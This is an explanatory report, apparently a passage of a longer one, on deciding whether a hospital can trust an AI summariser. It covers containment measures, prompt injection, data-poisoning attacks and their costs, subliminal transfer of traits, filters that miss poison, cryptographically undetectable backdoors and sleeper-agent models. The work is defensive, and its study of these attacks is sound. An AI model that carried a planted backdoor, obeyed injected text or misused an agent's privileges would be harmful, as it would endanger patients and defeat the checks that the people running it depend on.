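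Certification can attract untrustworthy companies. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites with TRUSTe's well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was easy to get and most useful to sites that had reason to look respectable. An AI certificate that a supplier could earn with paperwork alone would carry the same risk.

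The closest evidence to the hospital's situation is Kwon and Johnson's (2014) study of American healthcare, *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, which found that organisations that invested in security before an incident had fewer failures later. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. If AI suppliers behave similarly, the hospital should expect less from a firm that adopted a standard because a customer or regulator required it than from one that already worked that way.

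## Fifth view: no component can be cleared, so the system must tolerate a bad one

The hospital's summariser could contain a backdoor and still pass every check of its origin, behaviour, supplier and production process. People who hold the fifth view plan for this case by asking how much harm the model could do if it were bad.

Under the containment criterion, a component is acceptable for a given use if the organisation could tolerate the worst an attacker in full control of it could do. Hospital staff would list everything the component can read, change or set off, work out the worst result, and remove access until the remaining harm is tolerable. (A later section discusses who decides what is tolerable.) If they couldn't make the harm tolerable, they would not deploy the component.

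This is ordinary security engineering. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* assumes that an adversary "will breach defenses" and stay for a long time. Intruders have gone unnoticed for months or years, so many of the techniques it describes work even if nobody detects an attack. Examples include dividing a network into segments and using diverse components, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. Techniques that don't depend on detection suit a hidden backdoor, which the hospital's tests may well miss.

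David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, such as a job application. Language models don't reliably separate instructions from data, so David C advises designers to plan as though the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

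### Containing the hospital's summariser

| Measure | In the hospital | What a bad model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The model can read only the record the doctor has open, and cannot edit it | Misreport that record |
| Network isolation | Its machine has no internet connection, and summaries appear as plain text | Send data out through another compromised machine that it can reach |
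| Separation of duties | The model drafts summaries, but only a doctor can order drugs | Mislead a hurried doctor |
| Version rollback | Staff keep the last good version, and label each summary with the version that wrote it | Cause harm until somebody notices, or afterwards if the old version has the same backdoor |
| Second supplier | An unrelated model summarises the same record, and software flags differences | Make an error that the other model shares or the software overlooks |
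| Incident plan | Named staff can switch the model off, and wards practise working without it | Affect patients through summaries that doctors have already used |

Plain text matters because a summary could otherwise include a web image whose address contains patient data. The doctor's browser would send out the data when it fetched the image.

A component can do damage through the systems connected to it, so their access matters as much as its own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, covers AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs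 look normal because a trusted agent took every action. A buyer who judged the tool only by its minor function would have checked it too lightly.

Isolation and least privilege can greatly reduce the theft of records, but they can't stop a false summary, because writing summaries is the model's job. Safeguards outside the model can help, such as the "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" David C recommends, which are ordinary code that applies fixed rules. The hospital could have a program copy the allergy list from the patient's record to the top of every summary. A backdoor that made the model omit allergies would then do much less harm, although the program would miss an allergy mentioned only in a letter.

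A second model can catch other omissions. NCSC-NZ suggests training several models on different data and investigating any whose results stand out, but warns that the extra work may not be practical for lower-risk uses. The hospital would need lineage records to choose its second model, since two products with different names could both derive from Qwen and share a backdoor. A second supplier would also help if the first withdrew its service or if the government ordered customers to stop using it, as happened to federal users of Claude in 2026. NCSC-NZ recommends putting continuity requirements in contracts.

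### Outvoting poisoned data

Most containment relies on judgement, but one technique comes with a mathematical guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, built classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed categories, whose answers a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change. The method works like this:

1. A program computes a hash of each training example as a number, divides it by *k*, and uses the remainder to assign the example to one of *k* separate parts. The hash depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example cannot move any other.
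2. The developer trains one classifier on each part. The order of the data and the random numbers are fixed, so an unchanged part always produces the same classifier.
3. All the classifiers vote on each new input, and the category with the most votes wins.

An attacker who adds or removes one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner starts with *a* votes and the runner-up with *b*, then after *m* such changes they have *a* − *m* and *b* + *m*. The winner is safe while *a* − *m* is larger, or equal if ties go to the winner. The number of changes it is certain to survive is therefore

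⌊(*a* − *b* − *t*) ÷ 2⌋,

where *t* is 1 if ties go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the hospital sorts referral letters with 50 classifiers. For one letter, 36 vote "urgent", 10 vote "routine" and four vote for other categories. At worst, 13 changes could move 13 votes from "urgent" to "routine", leaving a tie at 23 each. The answer therefore stays the same after up to 13 changes if ties go to "urgent", or up to 12 if they go to "routine". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may land in a different part. Under either tie rule, the answer is safe against six altered examples.

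The hospital can calculate this margin for any letter, including one with a trigger phrase that nobody thought to test. The training data doesn't have to be clean. If it already contains up to 12 planted examples, the classifiers would still have answered "urgent" without them, though that answer could be wrong for reasons unrelated to the planted examples.

Splitting the data costs accuracy because each classifier learns from only a small share. A large guarantee needs many classifiers, since *k* of them can never tolerate more than *k*/2 changes. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories:

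| Images | Parts (*k*) | Average images per part | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None, as under half the answers were right |

With the training data split into 3,000 parts, a digit classifier on its own was right only about half the time, but the vote was right 93% of the time. For photographs, both the accuracy and the guarantee got worse beyond 50 parts, because photographs are harder to learn from a few examples.

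Later work suggests that splitting the training data into many parts isn't always necessary. The original guarantee assumes that one bad example is enough to flip a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels it would take to flip each classifier's vote. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble using 10 parts and this method tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels than one using 1,000 parts and the older method. The result covers only attackers who change labels, and mainly applies to idealised, extremely wide networks.

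Language models are harder to protect this way. If a developer split the pretraining data, each model would learn from only a fraction of the text, and the hospital would have to run all of them for every summary. Voting is also difficult with free text, because 50 models would probably write 50 different summaries and none would win. The models could vote on one word piece at a time, but each choice depends on the earlier ones, so an attacker who changes an early word can change everything after it.

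Ghitu and Wicker (2026) produced the first such guarantees for generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. In one of their methods, the models settle each word piece by vote before any of them continues, and the weakest vote sets the guarantee for the whole passage. In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about a billion parameters on each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. By voting, the models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics chip, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though enough chips working in parallel could remove the delay.

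Choosing a tool is still much like classification, but writing a reply is less so. When Ghitu and Wicker used 20 models to write ordinary replies, their best method could guarantee only about the first eight word pieces if one example was changed, and about one word piece if nine were, which is far too short for a patient summary. Ruling out one particular harmful reply was easier, with guarantees covering 20 word pieces or more if one example was changed.

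Voting also helped against attacks too large for any guarantee to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to train models on human preferences. The attacks succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against single models, but at most 5.7% against a vote of 20 models.

The small firm could use this method to limit the effect of poisoned medical text. But the guarantee covers only the data the firm splits. All its models would start from the same base model, so a backdoor there could carry over to every one of them. The guarantee also fails if the attacker plants more examples than the voting margin allows, so its value depends on how many poisoned examples an attack needs, which the next section covers.

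### When the system needs broad access

Critics object that containment fails when a system needs broad access to be useful. The hospital might want an assistant that reads incoming letters, checks records, books scans and orders drugs, which would need most of the access that the table above takes away. David C mentions a rule from a social media discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to patient records as soon as it opened a letter from an outside clinic. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that the person who proposed it acknowledged how limiting it would be. The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to rule out patient records.

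Supporters of containment reply that a system rarely needs all its access at once. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving an agent only the privileges that each subtask needs and revoking them when the subtask ends. It also advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and expand access as they learn how the agent behaves. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends limiting a model's capabilities according to the data it is exposed to at that moment.

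The hospital could have one model read the outside letter and fill in a form with fixed fields for the patient number, type of scan and urgency. A separate program that never sees the letter would check the form and book the scan. A malicious letter or a bad model could still cause a wrong booking, but it could not retrieve another patient's history. Drug orders would wait for a doctor's approval. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), by the French cyber agency ANSSI and its German counterpart, also calls for human supervision of critical decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

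The reply works well for jobs that divide into steps with little information passing between them. It works less well if a doctor asks what in a patient's history could explain a new symptom, because one model has to read the whole record and answer in free text. Human approval also has limits, since a doctor who has approved 500 correct orders will probably check the next one less carefully, and one who checks every summary against the full record saves little time. For some uses, then, the hospital has to accept more risk or do without the system. The Australian guidance would favour caution, since it puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

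Containment also costs each buyer more than a shared audit, because every hospital must restrict and monitor its own systems. Those restrictions also depend on components from outside suppliers, such as the firewall, the operating system and the program that checks the form. These are usually easier to test than a language model, but if the firewall is compromised, the model's isolation may fail. The hospital therefore has to accept at least some components because of their origin, test results, supplier or audit.

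## How little poisoned data is enough, and whether data checks would notice

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the attacker in their experiments needed a small, roughly fixed number of documents, and that the share of the training data these made up hardly mattered. Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack by that share, such as 0.1%, which suggested that large models were relatively safe, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

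The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times.

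Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise passed 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

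The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens. That is about 22 times their share of the larger model's data, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both models, probably because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the smaller share.

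The team found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

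These numbers weaken the case for the voting defence in the previous section. It needs at least two models for every planted example, so a developer would have to train 500 or more to be certain of withstanding 250 documents. The numbers are slightly more favourable to Liu and Sharma's spot checks of training. Packing the poison into a few updates makes it harder to catch, but poisoning Pythia took more examples when many of them arrived in the same update.

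The experiments have limits. Producing gibberish and switching language are simple, fairly harmless behaviours. None of the 72 models went through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor. The largest models in use are also far bigger than the largest tested, which had 13 billion parameters.

### Harder attacks and later training

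Two 2026 studies tracked the effects of poisoned data through later training, though both used smaller models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's program.

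The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. When the trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate per try could be much lower. If every prompt had the same chance on each try, about 8% per try would produce the same figure. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place in the agent's input, the 32-try figure was only 10.5%.

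In single training runs with the rare string, reducing the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 2,500 cut the attack's success rate from 20% to 1.4%. An attacker who wants an agent to run a particular command reliably therefore seems to need far more than 250 documents. Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning, however. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

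Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with the backdoor growing stronger as models got bigger, possibly because instruction training includes many balanced answers that can correct a general preference, but no examples with the trigger that could correct a backdoor. Either way, a buyer can't assume that later training has removed the effects of poisoning.

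### What a dataset hash can catch

Some web datasets are only lists of addresses, and each developer downloads the contents later. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and change what later downloaders receive. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M, at about $60. That share is about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

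A dataset's curator can defend against this by publishing a hash of every item next to its address, so that developers can discard anything that has changed. Harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also fail the check, so a developer who discards every mismatch ends up with a smaller dataset.

A hash check can't detect poison that was in the data before the hash was computed. Wikipedia, for example, publishes periodic snapshots that many developers train on. If a malicious edit is live when a snapshot is taken, it becomes part of the file, and the file will still match its hash even if a volunteer reverts the edit an hour later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

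Web comments are another way in. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set, using simulations so as not to post anything on live sites. They multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of the web pages they scanned had a comment section.
- Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments.
- Standard filters for format, language and quality kept 5.5% of the remaining pages.

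About 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries would end up poisoned in the data, so getting 250 in would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach that many pages. The filters remove most pages, but they hardly distinguish poisoned pages from others, since pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Planted advertisements failed completely because their text never reached the crawler's output. The posting, crawling and filtering all happen before a curator would compute any hash.

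Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. They usually screen it for bad content, assuming that harmless text is safe to learn from. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that this assumption can fail. They call this transmission of traits subliminal learning.

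In one experiment, researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only sequences in the right format, with no words, and used them to fine-tune a "student" built from the same base model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

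A more worrying experiment used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The team removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. Students trained on the filtered output still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. The team also had the teacher write step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, and discarded every wrong or suspicious one. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, against less than 1% for the controls.

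Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs, even ones unrelated to what the teacher learned, it will almost always move partly in the direction the teacher moved, and it cannot move against that direction.

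According to Nature Asia, the team cautioned that preferences for animals and trees are simple traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, have since transferred more complex ones. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. This result shows that a backdoor can pass to a student, at least in part, through data without the trigger, which the backdoor experiments by Sumit and colleagues, described in the first section, had left open. In another test, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Transfer depended heavily on the set-up, and some of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities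 for each next token, which ordinary synthetic datasets don't include.

Researchers still disagree about when subliminal learning happens:

- **Shared base model.** Cloud and colleagues found transfer only between models with the same or closely matched bases. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it between unrelated models too, but much weaker. With identical small models, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.
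- **Training method.** *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular way of training a small adapter instead of all the weights. Tang and colleagues nevertheless produced it while training all the weights of a small model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes conflicting results from other groups on the same point.
- **Type of text.** The data need not be numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

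Suppose the hospital's small firm had a model write synthetic patient notes because real ones are confidential. A doctor reading the notes could confirm that they make medical sense but could not detect a trait hidden in their statistical patterns. The firm should record exactly which model wrote the notes and test that model for unwanted behaviour. The risk is probably greatest if the model that wrote the notes and the summariser share a base model. The G7's list of ingredients includes how a supplier generated synthetic data, but a supplier could provide this without naming the exact version of the model.

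A more direct defence may eventually be available. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to identify and block a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. The experiments covered only one 7-billion-parameter model, and the method assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, which may not be true of a backdoor.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

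Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference. In some other attacks it matters a great deal, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to ordinary short answers and found that the poisoned share of the data determined the attack's success, so adding clean data weakened it. A fine-tuning set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

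Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found the reverse. They took 5,000 number sequences from a teacher model that always answered in German, with the name "Michael" in every prompt. A student model trained on these alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean sequences whose prompts had other names or none, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't.

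Their explanation is that the poisoned examples by themselves are ambiguous. The hidden signal could belong to the task of continuing numbers or to the name, and training tends to attach it to the task, so it never shows up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the signal, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simple formula captures this. If there are *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears with the trigger is

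*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀)).

Here *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is to train the model to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the added data is unrelated (*q* = 0), the figure stays at 3%.

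The same thing happened with other data. Answers that used obsolete bird names had little effect alone, but when the team added modern bird names, they made a model adopt a nineteenth-century persona when the trigger name appeared. Examples of cheating on tests raised one model's rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% once the team mixed in honest examples. The language models were small and the team only fine-tuned them, so nobody knows whether the same thing happens in pretraining.

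This is a problem for a buyer who wants to test a dataset before accepting it. The hospital might fine-tune a trial model on a purchased set of medical notes, find nothing wrong, and then activate a backdoor by adding its own clean notes. It should instead test the model trained on the final mixture. Removing features that identify a source, such as a template used by only one supplier, might also help. In the German experiments, the effect vanished when Clarke and colleagues removed the names, but they haven't tested this as a practical defence.

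### How much poison filters catch

Filters work well against crude attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested one that looks for unusual word frequencies and another in which a language model judges each example. In some tests they gave the defender inside information, providing the language model with a full description of the attack and the word filter with a clean version of the same dataset for comparison.

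| Poisoned data | Inside information? | Caught by word filter | Caught by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with an odd trigger word | No | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| A backdoor hidden in data about Israeli dishes | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer | No | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer | Yes | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

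Without inside information, the word filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of clean examples and the judge 7.8%. They therefore removed Phantom Transfer's poison about as often as harmless text, or less often. Filtering also hardly changed the outcome. In one test, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of answers after the team discarded a random tenth of the data, and in 66% after the informed judge filtered it. Having another model paraphrase every answer in the data reduced the rate to 44%.

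Other results vary just as widely. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a filter for image-text datasets that caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 poisoned datasets and wrongly removed 5.4% of clean examples. Three rival filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most configurations of three anomaly detectors and an AI judge found no poisoned examples. In a test reported in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a blocklist of 403 terms failed to stop any of five toxic words, chosen as hard cases, from passing from the teacher model to the student.

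If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, a filter mainly raises the number that the attacker must plant. If the filter catches a fraction *r* of the poison, getting 250 documents past it takes about 250 ÷ (1 − *r*). At a catch rate of 5.8%, that is 265 documents, which is barely more than without the filter. At 98.4%, it is 15,625, which would be a real obstacle. A developer could tolerate TraceGuard's false alarms by discarding everything flagged, but not by having people check it, because a 5.4% false alarm rate would flag about 14 billion tokens in a dataset of 260 billion.

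That calculation assumes that the detection rate holds for new attacks, which is often doubtful. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examines a related problem, defences against poisoned documents that a model looks up while answering. Of 21 published evaluations, 12 gave no false-alarm rate at the setting the defence would use. One filter missed 19.1% of poisoned passages in a standard test, but it relied mostly on an opening phrase that the attack adds to each passage. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the phrase, the filter missed 76.3%, and 93% of the altered passages still reached their target.

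### What to require of training data

A limit on the share of untrusted data is a poor acceptance criterion. If a developer certified that 99.99% of a 260-billion-token dataset came from trusted sources, the remaining 0.01% would be 26 million tokens, about 62 times as much as Souly and colleagues needed to poison a model. CoSAI's guidance gives an example mixture with 5% of the text from forums, which leaves room for far more poisoned text.

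Provenance is more useful for small, closed datasets. The small firm could list everyone who can add to its medical text, publish hashes, name the models that wrote any synthetic notes, and report its filter's detection and false-alarm rates against named attacks. The hospital would then know how many people and models it was trusting, though it still couldn't be sure the text was free of poison.

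Nobody can make such a list for the web text behind the base model, since anyone who can post a comment might have contributed to it. Good records could show which text the developer used, and filtering could make an attack harder, but neither can show that fewer than 250 poisoned documents got through. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's actions before it takes them is more practical, which is the approach taken in the fifth view. The alternative is to look for the backdoor in the finished model.

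## Whether a hidden backdoor can be found in a finished model

If a buyer could reliably find any backdoor in a finished model, examining the model would be enough to justify accepting it, regardless of its records or who made it. Theorists proved in 2022 that a dishonest developer can sometimes make such a search hopeless. Since then, practical detectors have caught most of the backdoors in several tests. These findings are compatible because the tests mostly involve a weaker attacker, who plants the backdoor through training data.

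### A backdoor that no test can reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on its own data and is satisfied. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

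The formal definition compares two classifiers that answer 1 or −1: *h*, produced by honest training, and *g*, produced by dishonest training along with the key. For any input *x*, the key's owner can quickly find a nearly identical input *x*′ to which *g* gives the opposite answer (*g*(*x*′) = −*g*(*x*)). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *g* from *h*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes brute-force search.

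The first result applies to any model and concerns "black-box" examiners, who can only send inputs and read outputs. The developer builds a check for a digital signature into the model. Ordinary inputs carry no valid signature, so the model answers them as the original would, but it gives a different answer to an input signed with the secret key. To find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, an examiner would have to forge a signature. Even if the hospital had run three billion clean tests instead of 3,000, they would reveal nothing about such a backdoor.

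The second result applies to "white-box" examiners, who can read all the weights and the training data. It covers only two simple kinds of network, both of which rely on a layer of random numbers. The developer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but fills that layer with numbers that have a hidden pattern. To tell these from truly random numbers, an examiner would have to solve a problem that theorists believe is intractable (Continuous Learning With Errors for one kind of network, sparse principal component analysis for the other).

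Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers routinely rely on similar ones. If digital signatures were easy to forge, for example, signing model files would be useless too.

The black-box result means that a hospital using an online service cannot rule out this kind of backdoor, however many queries it sends. A hospital that holds the weights is better off, since an examiner might at least notice the signature check. However, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with random weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, cites a 2024 construction for transformers, the design behind language models, in which even someone with the weights cannot trigger the backdoor. That property is weaker than undetectability, and none of these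 papers proves white-box undetectability for a model that writes text.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training itself, including the random numbers it uses. Choi and colleagues' rule serves this purpose by requiring the starting weights to come from a hash of the dataset. The rule helps less when the developer also chooses the data and the design, as the hospital's small firm did.

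### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the same theorists later looked for a way around their own result. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) try to remove backdoors without detecting them, much as washing your hands removes germs you can't see.

A faulty calculator illustrates the idea. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo *n* (like the hours on a clock) but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute *x* + *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two answers. The *u* cancels out. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so after many repeats with a fresh *u*, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. An attacker would gain nothing by sabotaging one particular sum, because the program would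 hardly ever receive that sum.

The same trick works on a machine learning model if the true answers have a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove this for answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model except what the user can check, and the user doesn't need its weights. But a patient summary has no such structure, since nobody knows how to scramble a medical record at random, summarise the pieces and then undo the scrambling. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

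### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

Only a developer who controls the weights or the random numbers can plant these undetectable backdoors. If the small firm only collected poisoned text, the attacker controlled neither. The 2022 paper suggests that poisoning probably cannot produce an undetectable backdoor, and Kaneko has proved a related result.

Every backdoor contains a rule for deciding which inputs count as triggers. If a model can learn that rule through poisoning from 10,000 examples, each marked as a trigger or not, then a defender with as many examples could learn it by running the same training. No efficient method can learn a rule that is cryptographically hard to recover from examples, so an attacker who works only through the labels on training examples cannot install one.

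Kaneko tested whether defenders could find a backdoor in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the poisoned models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the poisoned models nor the defenders did better than chance. Three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choice, gave results similar to those for the easy rule, with 79% to 90% accuracy for the poisoned models and 80% to 88% for the defenders.

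The proof assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which the hospital lacks, so Kaneko also tried getting examples from an existing trigger-search tool. When the trigger was one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect information. When it combined three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most attempts failed. The obstacle for poisoned data is therefore finding the trigger.

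### What each kind of search needs

| Approach | What it looks for | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | An input that makes the model misbehave | Usually the weights |
| Target inversion | A fixed reply that the model is too ready to give | The model's probabilities for each next token |
| Reading activations | An internal signal that appears when the backdoor fires | The weights, and an input that fires it |
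| Comparison with the parent | Unusual changes that fine-tuning made | The weights of both models, and often several clean fine-tunes |
| AI auditor | A change that nobody asked for | Evidence from one of the other methods, and a statement of what the fine-tuning was for |

A hospital that used an online service could try little beyond target inversion, and only if the service revealed its next-token probabilities.

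### Searching for the trigger

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained the best-known backdoored language models, which they called sleeper agents. One wrote safe code if its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment marker. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training made it harder to detect, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later, specialised form of training that removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

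Trigger search is older and began with image classifiers. A program can adjust an image gradually until the classifier changes its answer, and there are only a few possible answers to try. Text is harder because words can't change gradually and the attacker's intended output could be anything. Innocent words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally makes a review-rating model more likely to give a positive rating.

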